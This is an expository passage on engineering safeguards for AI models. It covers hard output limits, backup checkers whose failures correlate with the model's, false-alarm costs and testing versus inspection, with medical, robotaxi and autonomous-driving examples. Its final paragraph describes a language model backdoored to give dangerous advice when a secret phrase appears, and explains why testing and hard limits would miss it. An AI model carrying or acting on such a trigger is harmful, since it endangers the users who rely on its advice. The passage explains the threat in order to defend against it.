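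### Hard limits and backup systems

A hard limit is a rule outside the model that blocks certain outputs or actions, whatever the model computes. Suppose a model recommends insulin doses, usually between 2 and 12 units, and an error in a patient's record leads it to recommend 80. A separate program that holds back any dose above 15 units would stop this, even if nobody knew why the model recommended 80. Waymo's restrictions on flood-prone roads and freeways work the same way.

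The limit causes delays when an unusual output is right. A patient who really needs 20 units has to wait until a doctor approves the dose, and a passenger whose taxi cannot use the freeway has a longer journey. Limits also miss harmful outputs that look ordinary, such as a dose of 12 units for a patient who needs 2. A hospital that uses a model to decide which pneumonia patients to admit cannot forbid "send home", since that is the right answer for many of them. It could forbid sending home anyone with asthma, but only if it already suspected that the model was wrong about those patients.

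A backup system checks the model's decisions by a different route. How much it helps depends on how often it fails in the same cases as the model:

P(both fail) = P(model fails) × P(backup fails, given that the model has failed)

Suppose a model makes 100 severe errors in a million decisions and a backup catches 99% of errors overall. If the two failed independently, about one severe error would get through. But if the cases the model gets wrong are also hard for the backup, it may catch only 60 of the errors and let 40 through. Knight and Leveson found shared failures of this kind among 27 versions of one program.

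A backup doesn't have to be simpler than the model, and it can check people instead of a machine. In the ScreenTrustCAD screening study, AI backed up two radiologists who could not see its results. A mammogram with a high enough AI risk score went to a panel discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that triple reading did better than conventional reading.

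Backups usually raise false alarms. If the backup in the example wrongly flags 1% of the model's correct decisions, it causes about 10,000 unnecessary checks to prevent 60 severe errors, or about 167 for each error prevented. That may be acceptable if a check means a second look at a mammogram, but a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash.

### Errors that only inspection could reveal in advance

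People can often find a model's faults by testing it in the right situations, even if they don't understand how it works. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested an open-source driving system in simulation and on a track. The system showed only six of 14 basic driving skills and crashed about 1,000 times as often per mile as an average human driver. The tests also found previously unknown unsafe situations, even though the system's code was public. A test with a stopped school bus might well have exposed Waymo's fault before the release, without anyone inspecting the software.

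Inspection is most useful when the data contain the same mistake as the model, as they did for pneumonia patients with asthma. Selective prediction would not have helped these patients if the model was confident, and conformal prediction would have counted the model's answers as correct because they matched the records. Monitoring would have revealed the fault only after patients died, whereas a doctor could have spotted it in the asthma curve beforehand.

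Testing and hard limits can both miss a deliberately planted trigger. Suppose someone has trained a language model to give dangerous advice whenever a prompt contains a secret phrase of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10²⁰ possible phrases, so testing them all at a billion a second would take about 3,000 years. A hard limit wouldn't block the advice either if it looked ordinary. Someone who completely understood the model's internal workings would find the trigger, but nobody yet understands a large language model that well.
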